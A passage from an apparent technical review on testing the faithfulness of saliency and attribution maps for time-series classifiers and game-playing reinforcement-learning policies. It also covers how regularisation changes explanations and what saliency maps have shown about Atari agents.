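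This disagreement doesn't show that the removal test is wrong. When the shape was a raised level, the maps seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changed. A classifier may need only those points, in which case a faithful map would leave out the middle of the raised stretch. The removal test is at least meant to measure whether a map reflects the network, whereas covering the signal shows that the map matches the data.

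Tests of saliency maps have had similar problems in image research. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast scans, cites a benchmark that removed the top-ranked features and retrained the network. Several methods in that benchmark did about as well as random rankings. The case study also lists choices that can change the result of a removal test, including how large a piece to remove, what to replace it with, and whether to track the predicted class or the true one.

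Each test also needs to be run on a random map, ideally on many. If a method's score beats those of 99 out of 100 random maps, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The control should also be about as smooth as the real map, because the top fifth of a Grad-CAM map forms a few solid stretches, while the top fifth of independent random numbers is scattered. Using the map from a different recording as the control keeps the smoothness, but the map no longer corresponds to the input being tested.

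### Comparing maps with one another

Three of the measures compare maps without removing anything. Inter-class sensitivity compares the maps for the most and least likely classes:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = -\cos\big(M^{\text{most likely}}, M^{\text{least likely}}\big)$$

The cosine similarity between two maps is 1 if they have the same shape, 0 if they don't overlap and −1 if one is the negative of the other. A method fails if it highlights the same inputs for every class.

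With only two classes, a method can pass automatically. The two probabilities add up to one, so any input that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Integrated gradients of the two probabilities are therefore exact opposites and get a perfect score. Löffler and colleagues report that integrated gradients gave similar maps for both classes on every dataset, so they presumably explained the scores before softmax or discarded the signs.

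Robustness measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\text{Robustness} = -\max_{\lVert \hat X - X\rVert \le a}\lVert M(\hat X) - M(X)\rVert$$

In practice, the tester draws random inputs $\hat X$ within a distance $a$ of the original and records the largest change in the map. A method fails if the map changes a lot while the network's output stays almost the same. If the output changes too, the change in the map may be correct. The formula doesn't correct for the size of the scores, so dividing every map by ten makes a method look ten times as robust. The test is also slow, and for the TCN on one dataset it reached a 12-day time limit.

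Intra-class stability compares the maps of different recordings from the same class. It measures the distance between maps with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes that occur at different times. The score is based on the negative of the average distance between pairs of maps, so higher scores mean more similar maps. A low score can mean that the method is erratic or that the class contains several different patterns. Löffler and colleagues therefore advise against comparing stability scores across datasets.

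A map that is the same for every input gets perfect scores for robustness and stability, although it explains nothing. Both measures are useful only for methods that have already passed faithfulness and sanity tests.

### Comparing a map with labelled segments

Localisation, the sixth measure, needs data in which people have marked when something happened. For the screwdriver recordings, Löffler and colleagues kept the network's label at each time step where the map exceeded a threshold and erased the other labels. In their examples, the threshold was half the map's highest value. The score is the share of each marked segment that the remaining labels correctly cover. Variants give more weight to the start, middle or end of the segment.

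A low score may mean that the map is wrong, that the network relies on something outside the segment, or that the person who marked the segment placed it badly. Löffler and colleagues found that scores were highest in the middle and suspect that some segments were longer than the actions they describe.

The main score measures coverage but doesn't penalise highlights outside the segment. A uniform map would keep every label the network produced, so its score would equal the share of the segment that the network labels correctly. Broad, smooth maps have a similar advantage. Löffler and colleagues note that they could score the area outside a segment in the same way, which would expose such maps.

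### How the nine methods compared

Two of the nine methods fit a simpler model to the network's responses. LIME alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the outputs, and Kernel SHAP uses a similar fit to estimate Shapley values. The table lists the methods that stood out on each measure. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Measure | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
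| Sanity | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP | LRP, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM |
| Faithfulness (TI) | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Inter-class sensitivity | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
| Robustness | LRP, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Intra-class stability | Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | SmoothGrad, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
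| Localisation (U-Time) | Grad-CAM | LRP, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP |

No method scored best on every measure. Guided Grad-CAM had some of the best TI scores, but its maps often changed little when the researchers randomised the weights. Both results could be accurate. If a recording contains one strong burst, a trained network may depend on it and an untrained network may also respond to it. The map would then mark the right inputs without showing what the network had learned.

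Grad-CAM did well on four measures, but most of the results come from data that suits it. FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices have one variable each, so Grad-CAM's inability to separate features doesn't affect its results there. Its broad maps also help with localisation. On NATOPS, which has several variables, TI scores were the lowest overall.

The dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between FCN and TCN did, and regularisation during training also affected faithfulness. A ranking of methods from another dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well they will explain a new network.

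No method worked reliably on the bidirectional LSTM, although it labelled the screwdriver data slightly more accurately than U-Time, at 85 per cent against 83. Grad-CAM and its guided version don't apply to it because it has no convolutional layers. The other methods were judged by localisation, which makes it hard to tell a bad map from an accurate map of a network that uses information outside the marked segment. A bidirectional LSTM can use later readings to label an earlier one, which a policy can't do. The result is still a warning for recurrent policies because it agrees with the input-cell attention experiments, where accurate LSTM classifiers produced blank gradient maps.

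### Two tests on game-playing policies

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran a weight-randomisation test and a faithfulness test on five saliency methods that alter the screen, including SARFA and the squared-change score of Greydanus and colleagues. They applied the methods to Deep Q-Network policies for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game.

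Most of the maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the weights. The squared-change maps barely changed when only the output layer was random, even though that layer determines which action scores highest. Using black instead of blur to alter the screen made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the researchers measured the change in the chosen action's score instead of adding up the changes for all actions. The weak response to the output layer was therefore caused by the choice of target output, not by how the method altered the screen.

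Their faithfulness test works in reverse, starting with a fully obscured screen and uncovering about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time in order of rank. It measures the area under the resulting curve for two outputs, the Q-value and the chosen action's advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the state's value. The advantage results for Pac-Man show how much the fill used for obscured pixels matters.

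| Map | Test screen starts black | Test screen starts as random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, removing with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Black square moved across the screen | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Both methods scored clearly better than the random map when the test used the same fill as they did, and worse when it used noise. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA to blurring, it scored 1.12 on the noise test but fell to about the level of the random map on the black-fill test. In the main noise test, the random map had the highest advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though by margins far smaller than the variation between states.

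SARFA was generally best for the advantage, and the moving square was best for the Q-value. This supports choosing the method based on the output the user wants to explain. However, the paper's appendix gives SARFA's relevance term as the divergence itself, without the inversion in Puri and colleagues' formula. If the code does the same, the SARFA results are for a different score from theirs.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most uses of saliency maps on reinforcement-learning agents as exploratory and counts only two earlier studies with a quantitative, systematic analysis. One compared agents' maps with human gaze during training, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The 2025 paper relies mainly on LRP, which often failed the weight-randomisation test on the time-series classifiers. Löffler and colleagues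 tested only one of LRP's propagation rules, so their result may not apply to the 2025 paper's maps. Running the same test on the agents would show whether it does.

### Adapting the measures to a temporal policy

The simplest way to adapt these measures to a policy with a list of actions is to replace the class with an action. The entries marked as proposals below extend the measures by analogy and don't come from a study.

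| Measure | Version for a policy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Randomise the weights layer by layer and compare maps of the chosen action | Huber and colleagues, for single screens |
| Faithfulness | Replace high-ranked past inputs and measure the change in all action probabilities | Proposal |
| Inter-action sensitivity | Compare maps of the most and least likely actions, after subtracting the average action score | Proposal |
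| Robustness | Add noise at the level of the real sensors and compare maps only where the action stays nearly the same | Proposal |
| Stability | Compare maps from similar situations where the policy took the same action | Proposal |
| Localisation | Use a task where one past observation determines the correct action, and check that its lag scores highest | Proposal |

Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to the first row. In Pong, an untrained network's map might highlight the ball because little else moves. Adding a second ball that never affects the game, and training a policy with both balls present, would create a reason for the trained and untrained networks' maps to differ.

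The chosen action's probability may not be enough to test faithfulness. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that an explanation should cover an agent's whole behaviour, not just the action taken, because many agents sample their actions from a probability distribution. A suitable measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in all action probabilities, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the policy moves all its probability to actions that previously had zero probability. For continuous commands, the change in each command can be divided by how much that command normally varies.

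The class effects that Baer and colleagues found have a close parallel in policies. Suppose a policy gives "stay" a probability of 0.9 when its history contains only average values. If the original history also led it to stay, replacing more and more of that history with average values will leave the probability near 0.9, whichever map sets the order of replacement, so a good map and a random one will both seem to fail. Reporting the scores for each action separately would reveal this. Taking the replacement values from an episode where the policy chose a different action could change the decision.

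A second measure is the return over a rollout. *RICE* uses it to evaluate step scores, randomising actions at the steps ranked most important, much as the EDGE and AIRS tests did. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same approach for input features. It also describes the reverse test, in which removing the features ranked unimportant should leave performance nearly unchanged.

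A version for attribution maps of past observations, also a proposal, would compute a map at every decision and hide the top-ranked tenth of the history from the policy. The environment would respond normally to the policy's actions. Separate runs from the same starting conditions would hide the lowest-ranked tenth, a tenth chosen by a random map, or nothing. The map would pass if hiding the top-ranked inputs lowered the return clearly more than hiding random ones did, and hiding the lowest-ranked inputs lowered it less than hiding random ones did.

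The probability test should come first, on recorded histories, because the return also depends on what happens after the first changed action. As with window ablation, a policy can act differently and still earn the same return. In table tennis, one small change might put the arm in a position that never occurred in training, and most of the lost return would then come from the policy's failure to recover. Recording both the size of the first change in action and the final return makes it possible to separate these cases.

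## How regularisation changes the explanation

Two policies can earn the same return and still rely on different past observations, because the training data rarely determine which of several related inputs a network should use. The choice often depends on regularisation, which is anything in training that restricts what a network learns, usually to stop it from memorising its training data. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

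### Two copies of one signal

Suppose a policy has to output a signal $z$, and its history contains $1.1z$ at lag 5 and $z$ at lag 1. A linear network gives the right output whenever its weights satisfy $1.1w_5 + w_1 = 1$. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, and each form of regularisation leads to a different pair.

The L1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the stronger copy, which needs a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.909. Squaring penalises large weights disproportionately, so the L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is spread across both copies, with 0.498 on the stronger and 0.452 on the weaker. In a linear network trained on squared error, dropping inputs at random acts like a penalty on the squared contributions instead of the squared weights. Weak dropout therefore splits the output almost equally between the two copies. The table shows the results for $z = 1$.

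| | Weights at lags 5 and 1 | Contributions | Output without lag 5 | Output without lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.909, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.498, 0.452 | 0.548, 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| Weak dropout | 0.455, 0.500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three networks behave identically on every history that contains both copies, but their maps differ because training produced three different networks. All three maps are faithful, since each contribution equals the output lost when that input is set to zero.

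The choice of regulariser also affects how far back the policy appears to look. The gradient-weighted average lag is 5 steps with L1, 3.1 with L2 and 2.9 with dropout. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose penalising dependence on old observations, which would move all the weight to the newer copy and reduce the average lag to 1 step.

A small change in scale can reverse which copy is used under L1. If the older copy were $0.9z$ instead of $1.1z$, L1 would switch entirely to the newer one, while the older copy's contribution under L2 would fall only from 0.548 to 0.448. If engineers normalise the inputs so that both copies have the same scale, L1 favours neither, and the network's random starting weights can determine the map.

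### Dropout and weight penalties in a trained classifier

Löffler and colleagues tested the same three forms of regularisation on a real network. They trained their fully convolutional classifier on FordA, FordB and NATOPS, applying dropout, L1 and L2 separately at several strengths, and averaged the results over two random seeds. They compared how faithful the maps were using the TI score, which is computed by replacing the highest-ranked single inputs, and the TS score, which is computed by replacing a connected stretch around the top-ranked input.

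They expected dropout to make the network rely less on any individual feature. They predicted that this would raise TI, because TI can follow important inputs wherever they are, and lower TS. L1 should leave fewer, more important features and raise TS. L2 should even out the importance of the features, so that maps do about equally well on both scores.

| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Higher TI, lower TS | At low rates, better TI than either weight penalty on all three datasets |
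| L1 | Higher TS | Higher TS on all three datasets |
| L2 | Similar TI and TS | Higher TS on FordA and FordB |

Löffler and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their hypotheses. That seems too strong for L2, which favoured one score over the other on two of the three datasets. A dropout rate of 0.2 also improved faithfulness markedly on all three, which they call an outlier. With two seeds per setting, it is hard to tell whether that improvement was due to chance.

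Accuracy was a poor guide to these differences. The FordA models were within 1 per cent of each other in accuracy, but their faithfulness scores differed strongly. On NATOPS, dropout reliably improved accuracy, but gains in accuracy didn't consistently come with better TI, while losses tended to come with worse TI. At the extreme, an L1 strength of 0.05 left the network no better than guessing between the two FordA classes, so it had learned no decision for a map to explain.

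Dropout scored better than L1, which is harder to explain than the prediction suggests. The score rewards early falls in the output. In the example with two copies, it should therefore favour L1, because removing the top-ranked input takes away the L1 network's whole output but only half of the dropout network's. The weight penalties may have left the classifier with less predictive features, as Löffler and colleagues suggest, so that removing the top-ranked ones mattered less.

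The summary scores also limit what we can conclude. They combine all the attribution methods, including some that had failed the weight-randomisation test, so a change in the total could come from a few bad maps. A network's confidence also affects TI. If regularisation lowers a classifier's usual probability from 0.95 to 0.80, even a useless map that removes nothing important improves from −0.95 to −0.80. Scoring random maps separately for each regularised network would have revealed such shifts.

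The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training settings can change faithfulness scores, but weak evidence for any particular setting, because it used one architecture, three datasets and two seeds. It also tested no policies. A policy's training data depend on its own actions, so regularisation can change which histories it learns from as well as what it learns from them.

### Training a network to ignore low-gradient inputs

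Dropout and weight penalties affect attribution maps as a side effect. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, make better maps a goal of training. At each training step, their method:

1. computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input;
2. replaces the $k$ inputs with the lowest gradients by random values from their normal range, which gives an altered input $\tilde X$;
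3. runs the network on both versions and updates the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the low-gradient inputs are scrambled, which is zero if scrambling leaves the probabilities unchanged. The network therefore learns not to depend on those inputs. The published notation sorts the gradients by signed value, which would scramble the strongest evidence against a class first. However, the surrounding explanation makes sense only if "low" means close to zero.

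This procedure changes the network's behaviour. In the L2 network from the example, the copy at lag 1 has the smaller gradient, 0.452 against 0.498. Scrambling it changes the output, so training would shrink its weight until the network used only the copy at lag 5. The new map would be sparser and just as accurate, but the network would have lost its backup. If the two copies came from two sensors on a robot, a failure of the sensor supplying the lag 5 copy would now disable the policy.

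Ismail and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for ten artificial time-series datasets from the earlier benchmark, in which the informative blocks are known. The table shows how much more precise the maps were than random maps, averaged over the ten datasets. A negative number means they were less precise.

| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided training | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, guided training |
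|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Guided training helped the convolutional network and the LSTM with input-cell attention. For the plain LSTM, it raised recall with five of the six attribution methods, but precision stayed below that of random maps with all six. The transformer benefited little. Ismail and colleagues report that its recall improved, but its average recall over the datasets fell with four of the six methods.

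A separate test used LSTMs trained on series with the informative block early, in the middle or late. After ordinary training, the maps were better when the block came later. Guided training removed this bias. This matters for recurrent policies because their gradient maps can miss old observations that the policies use. But a map without this bias can still highlight many of the wrong features, as the precision results show.

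Accuracy was 99 or 100 per cent for every network and dataset with either kind of training, so guided training didn't harm performance on the test series. The guided networks may still have used different inputs, because each informative block contains many entries that carry the same signal.

The method also slows training and uses more memory. On a standard set of small photographs, each pass through the training data took about 75 seconds instead of 24, and memory use doubled. The user also has to choose how many inputs to scramble, which ranged from 2 to 80 per cent across datasets in the experiments with the two kinds of LSTM. Someone training a policy wouldn't know in advance how much of the history is irrelevant, and setting $k$ too high would train the policy to ignore observations it needs.

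Ismail and colleagues tested only classifiers, but a version for policies could compare action probabilities or commands instead of class probabilities. Fine-tuning an existing network with guided training also works to some extent. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell faster after fine-tuning as the top-ranked pixels were removed. The area under the accuracy curve dropped from 3,360 to 2,259, compared with 1,818 when guided training started from scratch.

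### Making the output smoother

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, take a more general approach called ExpO (explanation-based optimization). ExpO's fidelity version makes a network easier to explain with methods such as LIME. During training, it fits a linear model to the network's outputs near each input and penalises the part that this model can't explain:

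$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - g_x(x'_j)\big)^2$$

Here, $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ are random points near the input $x$, and $g_x$ is the best linear fit to the network's outputs at those points. The network can still respond steeply to an input, as long as the response is nearly linear. A second version, for images, penalises changes in the output near each training example, so it discourages steep responses even when they are linear.

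On seven regression datasets and a medical classification task, the fidelity penalty improved the accuracy of local explanations by at least 25 per cent, and predictions also improved slightly. None of these tests involved sequences or policies.

The start signal from the section on gradients shows how smoothing could affect a policy's gradient map. The saturated gate had a gradient of 0.0009, although removing the signal changed the output by 1. If the gate instead responded in a straight line from 0 to 1, the gradient would be 1, and removing the signal would still change the output by 1. As long as the signal is always either 0 or 1, the policy would behave the same, but its gradient map would be much more accurate.

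ExpO would encourage this change only if the random points covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Points drawn between 0.9 and 1.1 would all land where the gate is already flat, and therefore already linear. But too wide a range can discourage abrupt responses that a robot may need, for example when its foot touches the ground.

Smoother maps aren't necessarily more informative. *TriGuard* (2025) reports that stronger entropy regularisation on a handwritten-digit classifier made its maps drift less, with little effect on accuracy. The maps' entropy also rose, so the scores were spread more evenly over the pixels. Part of the gain in stability could therefore come from the maps distinguishing less between pixels.

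### Dropping whole objects from an imitation policy

Imitation learning provides one of the clearest demonstrations that regularisation changes a policy's behaviour. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) begins with a test in Pong. A policy trained on ordinary screens played badly when the researchers covered the score display, whereas a policy trained with the display covered played well whether the display was covered or visible. The first policy had used the score to predict the expert's actions, although the score has no bearing on where the paddle should go.

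The paper's remedy, called OREO, hides whole objects during training. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each screen and then reconstructs it. The compressed version is a grid in which every cell has one of 512 codes, and similar objects tend to get the same code. While the policy learns, OREO switches each code on or off at random. If $q(i)$ is the code of cell $i$, the mask and training loss are

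$$M_i = m_{q(i)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi\big(a \mid f(s)\odot M\big).$$

Here $m_k$ is 0 with probability one half and 1 otherwise, $f(s)$ is the policy's own grid of features for screen $s$, and $a$ is the expert's action. All cells with the same code are set to zero together. The remaining features are doubled during training so that their average stays the same.

Ordinary dropout switches off features independently, which rarely hides an object completely. If an object covers six cells with the same code, dropping each cell separately with probability one half removes the whole object one time in 64. OREO drops cells with the same code together, so it removes the object half the time, and the policy then has to predict the action from other objects.

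The main tests used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a number. A policy can use this number as a shortcut, since an expert often repeats an action. Each policy received one screen at a time and learned only from recorded games. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and human play is 100 per cent.

| Training | Mean score | Median score | Pong | Enduro |
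|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra regularisation | 73.2% | 44.1% | 3.2 | 241.4 |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 10.2 | 250.4 |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 11.5 | 341.8 |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 14.2 | 522.8 |

The last two columns are raw game scores. DropBlock removes square blocks of features, so it comes closer than dropout to hiding whole objects. OREO had the best score in 15 of the 27 games. Its lead is much smaller in the median than in the mean, so the mean depends heavily on large gains in some games. In Asterix and Breakout, OREO did worse than no regularisation.

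OREO also beat dropout on all four tasks in a driving simulator. On routes with one turn, the success rate was 43 per cent without regularisation, 59 per cent with dropout and 70 per cent with OREO. On routes with moving obstacles, the rates were 18, 26 and 30 per cent respectively, but the difference between dropout and OREO was smaller than the variation between runs.

To see what had changed inside the network, the researchers averaged the absolute activations in the last convolutional layer. In Enduro, OREO's activations covered the approaching cars, while those of the unregularised policy were concentrated around its own car and the scoreboard. These maps show what the network represents. They don't weight the activations by their effect on any action, so OREO's map looks like a better explanation without showing that the policy uses the approaching cars. OREO may represent those cars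 because its feature layers start from the weights of the autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct every object on the screen. The doubling of the Enduro score is stronger evidence that the policy learned something different.

Recorded data alone wouldn't have revealed the difference. On Pong with printed actions, the unregularised policy's accuracy on unseen expert recordings didn't predict its score in the game. The recordings preserve the link between the printed number and the expert's next action, just as every history in the earlier example contained both copies of the signal, but that link breaks when the policy chooses its own actions.

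OREO encourages the policy to use every object, including irrelevant ones, and doesn't identify the correct cause of an action. In the earlier example, dropout divided the contributions equally between the two copies. It would do the same if one of them were a scoreboard that happened to match the expert's actions. The policy would rely on the scoreboard less than before but wouldn't ignore it.

OREO also works only with images. For a policy such as the table-tennis one, a comparable method could hide all the ball coordinates at every lag in the window, or all readings from one joint. Hiding single readings would achieve little because the network could estimate each one from its neighbours. This adaptation is a suggestion, and it could easily hurt performance, since a policy without the ball coordinates has no good way to predict the action.

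### Regularisation in reinforcement learning

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms regularise the policy without dropout or a weight penalty, commonly by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of action somewhat random. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined 50 independently trained policies with different bonuses on two simulated control problems, Lorenz and KS. It measured each policy's complexity as the product of its layers' weight norms.

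Complexity tended to fall as the bonus increased, up to a threshold, and on KS it rose again beyond that. With common activation functions, the product of suitable norms limits how steeply the output can change with the input, so the bonus might also affect gradient maps. But a lower limit doesn't mean that the actual gradients are smaller or that the maps are more faithful. The study tested robustness and complexity, not attribution, so we don't yet know whether an entropy bonus improves a policy's maps.

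*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that most saliency studies look at a single trained agent and a few of its decisions. This usual way of studying game-playing agents can't show how regularisation changes the explanation. Researchers would have to train several agents with each regularisation setting, because otherwise a difference between two saliency maps could come from the random seed.

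### Better map, different policy or biased score

When regularisation improves a faithfulness score, the map may describe the same behaviour more cleanly, the policy may have learned a different behaviour, or the measure may favour the new network. These effects can occur together. A removal map scores each past input by how much replacing it changes the output, which helps to separate them.

| Effect | What the removal map does | What else to check |
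|---|---|---|
| Cleaner map of the same behaviour | Stays the same before and after regularisation | The attribution map moves closer to it |
| Different learned behaviour | Changes | Actions also differ on altered histories or in rollouts |
| Bias in the measure | Gets a better faithfulness score too | The attribution map is no closer to the removal map |

The smoothed gate shows the first effect, since its removal score stays at 1 while its gradient rises from 0.0009 to 1. The L1 and L2 networks show the second, since their removal maps are (1, 0) and (0.548, 0.452) even though they produce the same outputs on every recorded history. Removing inputs one at a time can miss duplicates, so removing pairs and longer stretches is also worthwhile.

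The bias in the measure is easiest to see by comparing two classifiers whose maps are both correct. Each reads eight time steps and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. In the first, replacing steps 5, 6 and 7 individually lowers that probability by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. In the second, replacing steps 2, 5 and 8 lowers it by the same amounts.

| | Important steps together | Important steps apart |
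|---|---|---|
| TI, three inputs replaced | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| TS, top step and its neighbours replaced | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average TS of random maps | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Largest drop from any three-step stretch | 0.60 | 0.30 |

TS is twice as high for the first network, although both maps are as accurate as possible. Subtracting the score of a random map doesn't fix this, because random maps score almost the same on both networks. Dividing TS by the largest drop that any stretch of the same length can cause gives 1 for both networks. For a policy with a short window, finding that largest drop takes only one run per position.

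This may explain part of what Löffler and colleagues found. If L1 led their classifier to rely on features that lie close together in time, TS would rise even if the attribution methods were no better at finding them. TI and TS would then give different results on whether regularisation helps because the spacing of the network's features had changed, not because one set of maps was more faithful.

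Löffler and colleagues recommend changing the regularisation when faithfulness scores are low. That makes sense while a team is still developing a policy, provided the team checks the new policy's behaviour as carefully as its saliency maps. It doesn't help explain a decision that a deployed policy has already made, because retraining produces a different policy. The team should also compare the two policies on the same set of histories, including recordings from both. If the team evaluates each policy only on its own rollouts, the maps can differ just because the policies encountered different situations.

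## What explanations have shown about learned policies

Researchers often use attribution maps to support claims about behaviour, for example that a game-playing agent aims at individual targets. But a map only scores inputs, and does not show what the policy recognises in them or how the policy acts as a result. Checking such a claim requires separate evidence, such as how the policy responds when someone moves the target.

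### What strong Atari agents responded to

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur-based maps to study recurrent agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, all of which beat human baselines.

The Pong agent won more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues believed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Since the ball and the opponent move predictably, the researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise sequence of actions that works against this one opponent.

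Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would show whether the agent has overfitted or, as suggested earlier, remembers the ball's path. An agent that follows the ball would move to the new path, while one that repeats a fixed sequence would miss. Until someone runs such a test, overfitting is a reasonable guess.

Once the agent had played its winning shot, the saliency maps centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues say this makes sense because neither paddle can change the outcome any more. But it is easy to find a reason for a highlight after seeing it. If neither paddle can change the outcome, none of the agent's actions matter, so the same reasoning could also explain a map with no highlights.

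In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map then highlighted the same alien shortly before the reward. This suggests that the agent aimed at single aliens rather than firing into dense groups. If so, moving the highlighted alien would move the shot.

The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, they highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. This finding doesn't establish that the missing penalty caused the agent to ignore ghosts. They could have tested that by adding a penalty and retraining, as AIRS did with the rewards in CyberBattleSim.

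### An agent with the answer printed on the screen

The strongest evidence from these experiments comes from agents that Greydanus and colleagues built to succeed for the wrong reason. The researchers added a few pixels to the top of each screen that encoded the action an expert agent would most likely take. One set of agents learned to predict the expert's actions with these hints available. A control set saw random values in the same pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both sets reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

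The maps clearly separated the two sets in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the first set. The researchers had a good idea of the right answer before they looked at any map, because they knew which information was available, but they didn't know how much each network used it. Scrambling the hints and measuring the fall in score would show that directly.

Thirty-one students compared a hint-using agent with a control agent in Breakout, first using ordinary videos and then using videos with saliency maps.

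| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-using agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7 per cent also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but participants mentioned the highlighted dots in their comments. The study shows that non-experts can learn something true from an accurate map, but not whether they would notice an inaccurate one.

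### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and collected, from 11 of them, 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 came from Greydanus and colleagues' descriptions of their strong agents, and none of these came with a test. The 46 claims don't include the hint experiment.

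Testing a claim can be simple, as one of the three tested claims shows. Saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so its developers placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and carried on with its usual actions. Others in the survey would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

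Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in three parts: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. They then change the game's state, for example by moving an object, and render the new screen with the game itself. This avoids a problem with blurring a patch of the screen, which can produce an image the game could never render.

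The method requires changes that preserve the concept the claim is about, such as moving a tunnel sideways in Breakout, which leaves it a tunnel. Moving the player may change several relevant things at once, so it would be unclear which one affected the agent.

### Moving bricks, changing scores and moving enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents without recurrent memory to play Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. They used saliency maps based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

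Many researchers had claimed that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. A saliency map of one screen seemed to support this because it highlighted a tunnel. But the highlight weakened when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, the original pattern didn't reappear on the other side. The highlight therefore depended on location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

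This result is good evidence against the claim that the agent treats all tunnels alike. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The result doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful either. An agent that always digs on one side may have learned to use tunnels only there, and an accurate map would then change when the tunnel moves.

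In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic and a given score tends to occur at a given place, so Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent used the score to guide its route. They tried resetting the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. Reward changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time was nearly the same as before.

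Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. However, the experiment also confirms the simplest reading of the saliency map, which is that the agent depended on the score, because changing the score changed how well the agent played. The map couldn't show what the agent used the score for.

The correlations between changes in reward and changes in object saliency were weak, from 0.04 to 0.27. According to the paper's text, only one of the four was statistically significant, but its table shows three. Neither claim is reliable, because the test wrongly treats successive time steps as independent observations.

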